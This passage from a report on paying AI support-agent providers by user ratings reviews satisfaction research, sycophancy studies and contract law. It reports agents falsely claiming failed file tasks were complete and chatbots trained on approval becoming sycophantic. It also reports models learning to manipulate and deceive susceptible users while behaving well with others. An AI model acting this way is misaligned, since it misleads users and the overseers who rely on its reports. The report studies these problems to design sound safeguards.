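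The same patients also answer both questionnaires, and a patient who generally gives favourable answers will do so on both, which makes the correlation look stronger. This effect can be large when the questions are similar and asked close together in time. In *Discharge Readiness and Patient Experience in the Hospital-to-Home Transition After Digestive Surgery*, patients who felt ready to go home scored higher on a recovery questionnaire, often by more than the 6 points that count as a meaningful difference. Feeling ready to leave and feeling recovered are nearly the same thing, so that result is weak evidence of how well the hospital performed.

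Payments under a contract depend on averages, which remove much of the noise in individual answers. In principle, experience and outcomes could be more closely linked across hospitals than across patients. But hospitals in the English study differed little in their average experience scores. When Black and colleagues adjusted the outcomes of the 11 busiest hip-replacement providers for patients' experience, the comparison hardly changed, although one provider moved from the "alert" range into the normal one. They conclude that experience can't stand in for outcomes, so a buyer who cares about both has to measure each of them.

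### What death rates miss

Outcome questionnaires can reveal differences that a standard technical metric misses. England began publishing individual surgeons' results in 2013, mostly as death rates after surgery. Only about 0.3% of hip patients die within 90 days, so the figures had to cover ten years of each surgeon's work. Even then, no surgeon's death rate was significantly higher than expected.

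*Do patient-reported outcomes offer a more sensitive method* (Varagunam, Hutchings and Black, 2014) used three years of questionnaires instead, adjusting for patients' age, illnesses, deprivation and health before surgery. Of 948 hip surgeons, 23 (2.4%) had results more than three standard deviations worse than expected, as did 14 of 1,130 knee surgeons (1.2%). Chance alone would produce about one in each group. Questionnaires can identify such surgeons because every patient's answer contributes to the score, while a death rate depends on a few cases.

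Many of these surgeons may have had worse results because of their hospitals. Using a more cautious statistical model and a lower limit of two standard deviations, Varagunam and colleagues first found 40 hip surgeons who were worse than expected. After they allowed for differences between hospitals, 15 remained, no more than chance would produce. For knees, the number fell from 28 to 5. An AI provider could have the same problem if users give its agent low ratings because the buyer has a slow booking system or outdated help articles.

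Surgeons accounted for only 1.6% of the remaining variation in hip patients' scores, and hospitals for 0.8%. The average hip surgeon in the study had about 69 patients with complete questionnaires, which gives a reliability of about 53% by the formula in the previous section. That is well below the 70% Roland and colleagues regard as acceptable for payment. The questionnaires are better than death rates at finding surgeons whose results deserve a closer look, but they are too imprecise to set most surgeons' pay.

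### Did satisfied patients die sooner?

The best-known evidence against paying for satisfaction is *The Cost of Satisfaction*, a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. They followed nearly 52,000 American adults who had answered five questions about their doctors' communication and the quality of their care. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care, had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay, and had a 26% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

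Doctors who give patients whatever they ask for could produce this pattern, since unnecessary tests and drugs cost money and sometimes do harm. Illness could also produce it, because seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may get longer appointments and may be more grateful for them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' health, but a survey can't capture everything a doctor knows about a patient's prognosis.

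In 2015, Xu and colleagues reanalysed data from the same national survey, and their results favour the second explanation. Satisfaction was significantly related to deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not to deaths it could have prevented. If excessive treatment were killing satisfied patients, the reverse would be more likely. Of five individual questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was related to mortality. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, so one year's answers are a poor guide to the care someone received over several years.

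Fenton's study therefore gives little reason to think that satisfying patients increases their risk of death, but it does undermine any assumption that satisfied patients must be getting the care that keeps them alive.

### Users who misjudge the help they got

Software developers similarly misjudged how AI affected their speed in a 2025 trial. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that it had cut their time by 20%. Before the trial, they had expected a 24% cut.

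That result no longer describes current tools. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considered both estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI might have helped most on those tasks.

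The finding about self-reports doesn't depend on which tools are current, because developers can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Watching a program write code may also feel easier than writing it, even when the task takes longer. Employees can tell a buyer how tiring a task was, but they can only guess how much time the agent saved. The buyer can measure that by timing tasks with and without the agent.

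*The RealHumanEval* (2024), a study of 243 programmers and seven language models, had a compatible result. Better models made the programmers more productive, but the programmers' preferences did not match their performance. Participants in both studies could run the code to see whether it worked, whereas an airline passenger is much less likely to spot an agent's mistake about baggage rules.

### Satisfaction scores that nobody gave

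Some support-software firms, including Intercom, now offer satisfaction scores that a language model assigns after reading each conversation. The buyer gets 10,000 scores a month instead of 800 and doesn't have to send a survey. But such a score is a technical metric, as this report uses the term, because nobody asks the user.

A score computed from a transcript cannot contain information that the transcript lacks, so it misses what happens after the conversation ends. It can still reveal problems within the conversation, such as a user asking the same question four times.

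Inferred scores can also be biased when some users don't give ratings. Suppose a firm trains a model on the 800 conversations that users rated, then uses it to predict ratings for the other 9,200. This method assumes that silent users felt the same as users with similar transcripts who gave ratings. If unhappy users tend to leave without giving a rating, the model will probably overestimate their satisfaction. The buyer can measure the error by phoning a random sample of users and comparing their answers with the inferred scores.

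If payment depends on an inferred score, the contract should also name the model and version that produces it. Otherwise an update to the model could change the score by several points even if the service stayed the same, and a provider that runs the model would be scoring its own service.

### Technical metrics can be wrong too

Ratings may seem valuable only because the buyer's technical metrics are poor. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, propose a standard language for writing service-level agreements for AI agents. A provider and buyer could use it to require, for example, that an agent begins its reply within one second on average over the last ten messages. The proposal extends an international standard for software quality and covers ten qualities:

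- correctness, efficiency and robustness, which includes reliability and security
- fairness and understandability
- how well the model suits the problem, and how consistent, concise, creative and varied its output is
- autonomy, meaning how rarely the agent has to ask the user for more information
- the ability to work with other tools and agents
- energy, water and carbon use

Software can calculate most of the proposed metrics, and none of those listed is a user's rating. This omission matters most for understandability, because two of its metrics measure how accurately a statistical method explains the model's decisions, not whether a passenger understood why the agent refused a refund. Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that creativity and diversity have no precise metrics yet, and that users of the language can't add their own metrics. Parties who want a satisfaction target would therefore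 have to write it in a separate clause.

Even a basic metric like task completion depends on who decides the task is complete. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested agents built on seven models in a real data-storage service spread over several sites. One task was to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived, and the other was to delete a file everywhere, "not just hidden". The agent had 30 seconds, and a separate program checked the files every three seconds.

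In the basic test, agents failed to get the copy in place on time in 23 of 56 trials and to delete the file fully in 16. Orzechowski and colleagues then compared four common ways of deciding whether a task is done.

| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
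| No error or alarm from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agents' own reports were almost useless for catching failures. In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had checked something first, but it ignored what it found, checked the wrong thing or accepted a copy that arrived late. The copy arrived late in four of the 23 failures and never arrived in the other 19.

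The model that read transcripts made the opposite mistake. It accepted no failures, but also none of the 40 successful deletions. It gave no usable verdict in 44 of the 56 deletion trials, so the way Orzechowski and colleagues set it up may be part of the problem. Still, the result is a reason for caution about basing payment on scores inferred from transcripts.

In a separate comparison, agents met the contract terms more often when they knew them, but their reports were still not trustworthy. Agents without the terms failed to meet them in 23 of 56 trials and reported all 23 as complete. Agents given the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking failed in only 8 trials, but they reported 6 of those as complete.

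Independent checks solved the reporting problem. When the checking program had to confirm each copy before the agent could report success, it approved 109 of 112, and later checks contradicted none of them. The program also made agents retry, which raised the charges for two Claude models by 5–17%, or 0.2–3.3 cents per task, excluding the cost of running the checks. The study covers only two tasks in one service, and the check on copies compared file sizes, not contents. But many customer-support tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, leave a record that a program could check in the same way.

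No people rated the agents in this study. A person who asked an agent to delete a file would probably have seen it disappear from its folder, read that the job was done and given a 5, even if another site still held a copy. In such a case, surveys can't replace checking the files, however many users answer.

### What to ask and what to check

For a support agent, the evidence suggests dividing the work between users and technical checks roughly as follows.

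| Quality | Can logs or checks show it? | Can users report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation made sense to the user | Barely | Yes |
| Whether the user felt respected | Partly, from the wording | Yes |
| Trouble outside the conversation, such as phoning the airline twice | Only if the buyer links its records | Yes |
| Whether the refund arrived | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the problem came back | Yes, if the user contacts the same company | Yes, if the survey comes late enough |
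| Whether the answer followed the airline's policy | Yes, if someone who knows the policy checks | Rarely |
| Whether the agent deleted or protected personal data | Yes | No |
| Whether the agent treats groups of users equally | Yes, by comparing many conversations | No, since each user sees only their own |
| Time saved compared with another method | Yes, in a randomised trial | Poorly |

The buyer should tie a separate share of the payment to user ratings of the first three qualities, provided that the survey has direct questions about them. Answers to a general satisfaction question also reflect users' opinions of other things, such as the refund policy. For accuracy, privacy and fairness, the buyer should pay for checks, because users are often content with a wrong answer and may even prefer one that flatters them.

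When logs and users' reports can show the same thing, logs are usually cheaper and harder to dispute, so users' reports are most useful where they contradict the logs. If 720 of the 800 rated conversations are logged as resolved, but 40 of those users say their problem remains, a person can read all 40 transcripts in two hours. Some users will have misunderstood, but others will have found failures that were logged as successes.

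## What happens when an AI agent is optimised for users' approval?

An AI agent trained to win users' approval can earn better ratings while becoming less helpful. In a live test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on users' heart reactions (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. No study has yet varied the payment terms to test how far a contract that pays on ratings would lead a provider to put approval ahead of helpfulness.

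A clinic or call centre that wants better ratings has to get many people to change how they work, and staff who beg for high marks know they are doing it. The provider of an AI agent can change all of next month's 10,000 conversations by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions. The provider can also train the agent on the ratings, or try several versions and keep the one that scores best. If that version scores well because it promises refunds too readily, every buyer could end up with an agent that does this, even though no one intended it.

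Large providers can search for such habits quickly. A provider with 100 buyers like the one in the running example gets 80,000 ratings a month. At about 2,400 ratings per version, it can test about 33 versions a month and detect three-point differences between them. The more versions it tries, the more likely it is to find an easy way to please users, which in the help-or-please model lowers the weight that ratings should get.

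### From the payment clause to the agent's behaviour

The evidence is stronger for some steps on this route than for others:

1. The clause makes higher ratings worth money to the provider. This follows from the contract.
2. The provider uses ratings to train the agent, write its instructions or choose between versions. OpenAI and Meta have done this without any such clause. That a clause would make providers do more of it is an inference.
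3. The ratings rise. Meta's live test showed this.
4. Part of the rise comes from pleasing users without helping them. Meta's test and several experiments support this, but one large experiment points the other way.
5. The buyer or its users lose by it. Experiments have found harm to people seeking personal advice. For customer support it is an inference, because there seem to be no published field studies of support agents whose makers optimised them for ratings.

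The health schemes described earlier give some reason to doubt the second step, since hospitals barely responded to small payments. But a software firm can try new instructions in an afternoon, while a hospital has to spend a lot to change what patients experience.

Researchers could randomly assign some buyers to pay according to user ratings and others to pay a fixed fee, then compare the two groups' ratings and the accuracy of the answers they received. The provider would have to run a separate version of the agent for each group, because if one agent served everybody, any flattery it learned for the first group would also appear in its answers to the second.

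### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

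OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report testing the effect of the ratings alone, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

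Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A provider paid on ratings would have had one more reason to release the update.

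The rollout took two days, and the full withdrawal took about one. A buyer can protect itself by requiring notice of updates and the right to return to the previous version. Undoing a software update is easier than undoing the retraining of call-centre staff.

### Training on users' reactions

In early experiments reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to single out those users and behave properly with everyone else. A buyer who read 80 random transcripts from such an agent would have a 20% chance of seeing none of the affected conversations.

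Han and colleagues ran a test at Meta with real people and found milder effects. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in 1,000. They trained a second model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The heart reward had a different weight in each of three versions of the chatbot. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users assigned to it at random.

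| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well beyond chance (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), while the smaller rise is less certain (1% to 19%). The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the preferences of expert annotators, not users. Safety scores also fell.

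People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with a farewell were twice as likely to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot say "bye" more often, and the most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A support agent could pick up a similar habit if its survey goes out whenever a conversation ends politely.

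The strongest version earned about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Training gained the extra 280 by making the chatbot's answers more cheerful in general, including the great majority that nobody rated. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. An airline's agent trained in the same way might learn to avoid saying no to customers without learning much about baggage rules.

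A provider can be guided by ratings without training on them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the predictions to decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

### Do users give higher ratings to an AI that agrees with them?

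When people ask about their own conflicts, they usually prefer answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third. In two of the three, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 7.

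| Experiment | People | Rise in rated quality when the AI took the user's side | Fall in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 0.64 points | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 0.90 points | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 0.46 points | 10% |

People rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher and were more willing to use the same adviser again. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the sycophantic one. The reply's tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were, so asking an agent to sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem.

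These figures probably overstate what a provider could gain by adding flattery to an ordinary agent. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few support agents treat users this way. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice.

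In a longer study by the same team, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with other people.

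In a smaller experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the 391 participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. This suggests that survey wording matters, because flattery may inflate answers about how a conversation felt more than answers about the information it provided.

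The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. In about 10,000 cases, the participant first discussed the decision with a chatbot. Half of these chatbots had ordinary instructions, and half were told to help participants feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards.

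Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are very small, and the last could easily be chance, but all three go against the idea that more flattery always earns more approval. Participants rated a newer model, GPT-5.2, 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o. In this setting, a provider would have gained more by upgrading the model than by making it more agreeable.

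In this experiment, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised already supported what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Users may like some agreement, but no more than ordinary chatbots already give. People may also want reassurance about a quarrel but accurate help with an investment. A passenger with a cancelled flight probably wants both, but none of these experiments tested customer support.

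If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, a payment clause might not make agents much more sycophantic than they are now, but it would give the provider no reason to reduce their sycophancy.

### Approval of conversations that could harm the user

Ratings from real conversations show a similar tension. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 1.5 million conversations and, separately, more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The resulting paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. One example is an AI that writes every message a user sends to a romantic partner.

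Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs, often because they said they regretted it. Some had sent a message the AI drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't realise it.

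This study can't show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask an AI to make decisions about their love life may also be more enthusiastic about AI. The association held across subjects of conversation, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal chats more generously than technical ones. The risk seems greater for an agent that supports patients with depression than for one that changes flight bookings.

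### How sycophantic are current models?

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, with no significant trend after 2024.

Measurements within single model families also show no steady progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where higher scores mean more sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5 at 1.77.

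These results are compatible because the tests set different standards. Anthropic's audit counts unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology, so a model can do well on it while mentioning mostly arguments that favour the user.

An agent can become more compliant when it has information about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and designed to get the model to agree. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 7 percentage points higher when a profile of the user came directly before the message. A buyer that connects an agent to its customer records should therefore test the agent with those records attached.

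### When users know that the answer comes from an AI

People may rate the same service lower if they know that an AI provided it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies and told half of them that a person had written the text. That half rated the replies' quality 0.64 points higher on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.99) and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more.

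A baseline from human staff may therefore be unfair to the provider. Suppose the buyer's staff score 85%, and the agent gives the same service, but knowing it is an AI leads 6 in every 100 users to choose a 3 instead of a 4. The agent then scores 79%, and its provider loses the $2,000 bonus. The 6 is hypothetical, because the experiment used advice on personal disputes and a different scale. Users who only want a refund may care less whether a person or an AI arranges it.

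The provider could use flattery to offset the lower ratings caused by the AI label. In the same experiment, taking the user's side raised rated quality by 0.90 points, more than the AI label lowered it. Knowing that the reply came from an AI did not make people less susceptible to flattery. A provider could also try to make users forget that they are dealing with software, so the contract should specify how and when the agent tells users that it is an AI.

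An independent firm could measure the penalty by asking a panel to rate the same anonymised transcripts, telling half the panel that an AI wrote the replies and the other half that a person did, and explaining the deception afterwards. The buyer could then lower the target by the difference between the two groups' ratings. The buyer would need to repeat the test every year or so, since the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI agents. An earlier section suggested comparing the agent with human staff in the same month to protect against rating inflation. That comparison still works for tracking changes as long as the penalty stays about the same.

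### How well do the safeguards work?

Delaying the survey should help if users learn in the meantime that the agent was wrong. This fits the low ratings from Claude users who regretted what they had done, but users who still held false beliefs gave high ratings, so waiting doesn't help when users never discover the error. Time alone may not be enough, since people in the three-week study still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful. A buyer should therefore send the survey after the refund was due, not simply a week later. None of these studies asked people to rate the same conversation again once they knew the result, so the benefit of waiting is untested.

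Other people may be less easily pleased by agreeable answers than the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's comparisons between AI answers, and calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. When the user had made an unjustified moral claim, the margin was 23.4 percentage points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, and −2.3 points among annotators from five countries recruited for another project on differences in values.

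These groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that outsiders are stricter. Another hint that they are is that OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong that ordinary users had not. But outsiders can't report whether an explanation made sense to the passenger, so they are better suited to checking whether the agent followed the airline's policy.

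AI judges also need checking, because they can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward flattery. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. A provider that trains its agent on satisfaction scores from a language model could have the same problem, even if it uses no user ratings.

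An agent would still flatter users to some extent if the payment ratings were kept out of its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of their training. Three tests measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Before any training on preferences between answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. This training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

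This doesn't rule out live ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because Yang and colleagues studied prepared sets of preferences, not a company that keeps adjusting its product to users' reactions. It does mean a buyer should measure an agent's sycophancy before signing the contract, so that both firms can see whether it gets worse.

If a contract bans the provider only from training on user ratings, the provider can still use them to choose the agent's instructions and versions. Banning every use of the ratings would stop the provider from learning from complaints, which is part of what the buyer is paying for. As a compromise, the contract could let the provider learn from half of the users and pay it based on the other half's ratings, but flattery that works on the first half will probably work on the second.

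Pairing ratings with accuracy checks has the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Meta rewarded all three versions of its chatbot for helpfulness and safety, but this did not prevent the losses. The losses were modest when hearts had a small weight, but four times as great when the weight was larger. Anthropic's researchers found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers on 360 test prompts, even though users' ratings seemed to favour them. Broader criteria may therefore weaken the effect of optimising for approval without reversing it.

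The provider's incentives depend on how the contract combines satisfaction and accuracy. If it pays on the average of the two scores, a provider gains by raising satisfaction six points even if accuracy falls four. If it pays the ratings bonus only when accuracy is at least 95%, a provider at 96% would lose the bonus by making that trade. A provider at 99% would still qualify after the drop, so the buyer should set the minimum close to the accuracy the agent can already achieve. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule for training, in which hearts count only for answers that are already helpful, but they have not tried it.

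A buyer could also ask users about flattery directly, with a question such as "Did the agent agree with you too easily?" In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on questions designed to detect sycophancy, and the average ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots were 2.3 standard deviations apart, a very large difference. Milder flattery may be harder to spot, and Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic AI objective about as often as the critical one. Adding the question to a survey would cost almost nothing, but the buyer should leave the answers out of the payment formula at first, because a provider paid on them could train the agent to hide its flattery better.

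## Would a court or an arbitrator enforce such a target?

A court or an arbitrator would probably enforce a target of 85% good ratings if the contract specified the survey that produces the score. American and English courts have long enforced payment terms that depend on someone's satisfaction. The leading cases concern factory walls, shopping-centre leases and hospital food, so applying them to an AI agent takes some inference.

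A clause can be binding even if one party cannot prove that the other broke it. Such a clause may be of little use to the provider if only the buyer knows which users received the survey.

### Honest or reasonable dissatisfaction

A promise to pay "if I am satisfied" can be binding. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (Spence, 1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre, provided that a property firm found tenants on terms that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never been bound, since he could always claim to be dissatisfied. The Supreme Court of California held that he was bound, because he could reject the leases only if he was genuinely dissatisfied with them.

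Spence described two tests. If the clause concerns commercial quality or whether something works, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, the court asks only whether the dissatisfaction is honest. The second test applied to the leases because, under the first, a judge would have had to weigh their length, the rents, the tenants' finances and many other factors.

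American courts generally prefer the reasonable-person test where they can apply it, which is also the position of section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, applied the test to the aluminium walls of a General Motors factory. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight and from a sharp angle. General Motors rejected the walls, and the main contractor refused to pay the subcontractor the remaining $23,000.

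The contract gave General Motors the final decision on "artistic effect", but those words came from a standard form, and the work was unpainted metal walls for a factory. Posner upheld the judgment for the subcontractor. He reasoned that a firm willing to accept the risk of a customer's whims would have charged more. If the contract had clearly allowed General Motors to reject the walls on taste alone, even an unreasonable rejection would have been valid, just as someone who commissions a portrait can reject it if they honestly dislike it.

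If the $2,000 in the running example depended on the buyer being "satisfied with the user experience", an American court would probably apply the reasonable-person test to a complaint that the agent gave wrong answers. A complaint that its jokes don't suit the airline is closer to the portrait example because it concerns taste, so the court would be more likely to ask only whether the buyer was honestly dissatisfied.

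### When users have to be satisfied

Users are usually not parties to the contract. In this they resemble an architect whose approval a building owner requires before paying. The Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, gives the example of a builder who will be paid $20,000 for repairs once the owner's architect is satisfied and issues a certificate.

| What the architect does | Does the owner have to pay? |
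|---|---|
| Is honestly dissatisfied, although other experts approve of the work | No |
| Admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate | Yes |
| Never inspects the work properly | Yes, if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
| Makes a gross mistake about the facts | Yes, on the same condition |
| Refuses because the owner asked them to | Yes, if the builder did the work |

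By analogy, a user who gives the agent a 1 because the flight was late is honestly dissatisfied, and the rating counts even if it is unfair to the provider. General Motors was also outside the contract in Posner's case, so a provider could argue that ratings must be reasonable too. That argument seems weak for a survey score, because a target of 85% already allows for some unreasonable users and the court only has to count the answers.

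The way the parties ran the survey is easier to challenge. If the survey firm treated 1 as the best score instead of the worst, it made the same kind of gross mistake as the architect. If it sent the survey to only 12 users, it is like the architect who never inspected the work. A court might then award the bonus if a proper survey would have reached the target, although the Restatement's examples concern one person's judgment, not an average.

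### Missing the target by a fraction

An American court would probably let the buyer keep the whole $2,000 at a score of 84.9%. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), a firm had to deliver a landlord's written consent by a deadline before a sublease could take effect. On the last day, its lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had agreed. A jury decided that this was close enough and awarded the firm $1.2 million, but New York's highest court held that substantial performance did not satisfy the condition.

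Under section 229 of the Restatement, a court may excuse a missed condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. A judge might therefore excuse a survey report that arrived a day late, but is much less likely to excuse a score below the target, because the score is what the buyer is paying the bonus for.

### A strict formula in an English hospital

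English courts give a buyer more freedom when the contract fixes the amount of a deduction than when the buyer has to judge the service. The main example is a dispute between a hospital trust in Essex and Medirest, a caterer owned by the Compass group. From 2008 the trust paid Medirest about £2.1 million a year, less £5, £15 or £30 for each fault. The trust could repeat the deduction after each set period if Medirest had not shown, to the trust's "reasonable satisfaction", that it had fixed the fault.

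According to the trial judgment by Cranston (2012) in *Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd v Mid Essex Hospital Services*, the trust sent Medirest a list of deductions in March 2009.

| Fault | What the judge found | Deduction claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Mousse one day out of date | Medirest removed it immediately, in front of the trust's staff | £84,450 |
| Bagels four days out of date | They belonged to patients or staff, and Medirest removed them immediately | £96,060 |
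| Ketchup three months out of date | It was not a brand Medirest used, and Medirest removed it immediately | £46,320 |
| Butter portions with no date | They were in the refrigerator with their box | £94,830 |

The deduction for butter equals 3,161 charges of £30. The trust insisted it could not be satisfied that Medirest had fixed a fault until it received an email or something similar, even when its own senior staff had watched the repair. Cranston held that this was unreasonable. By January 2009 the trust was claiming £587,000 for six months, more than half of Medirest's fee for that period.

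In a survey from late 2008 with 70 responses, patients reported very high satisfaction with both the catering staff and the food. A bonus based on their ratings would probably have paid Medirest well. But Medirest had failed for months to send proper monitoring reports, and patients had no way of knowing that.

Cranston held that the trust had broken a duty to cooperate in good faith and an implied duty not to make deductions arbitrarily. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned this decision in March 2013, as Ricciardello reports in *Articles of good faith*. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Mid-Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd*, Lord Justice Jackson reasoned that precise rules determined the size of each deduction. The trust only had to decide whether to use a right it already had, so there was no reason to imply a duty against acting arbitrarily.

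The trust still broke the contract by deducting more than the rules allowed, but it had repaid the money, so Compass was not entitled to end the contract over the deductions. The trust was entitled to end it, because Compass's genuine faults had earned more than the permitted 1,400 failure points.

A precise formula therefore protects a provider from wrong calculations but not from a buyer that strictly enforces correct ones. Under English law, the buyer in the running example could probably keep the $2,000 at 84.9% without showing that doing so was fair.

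### When the buyer decides the amount

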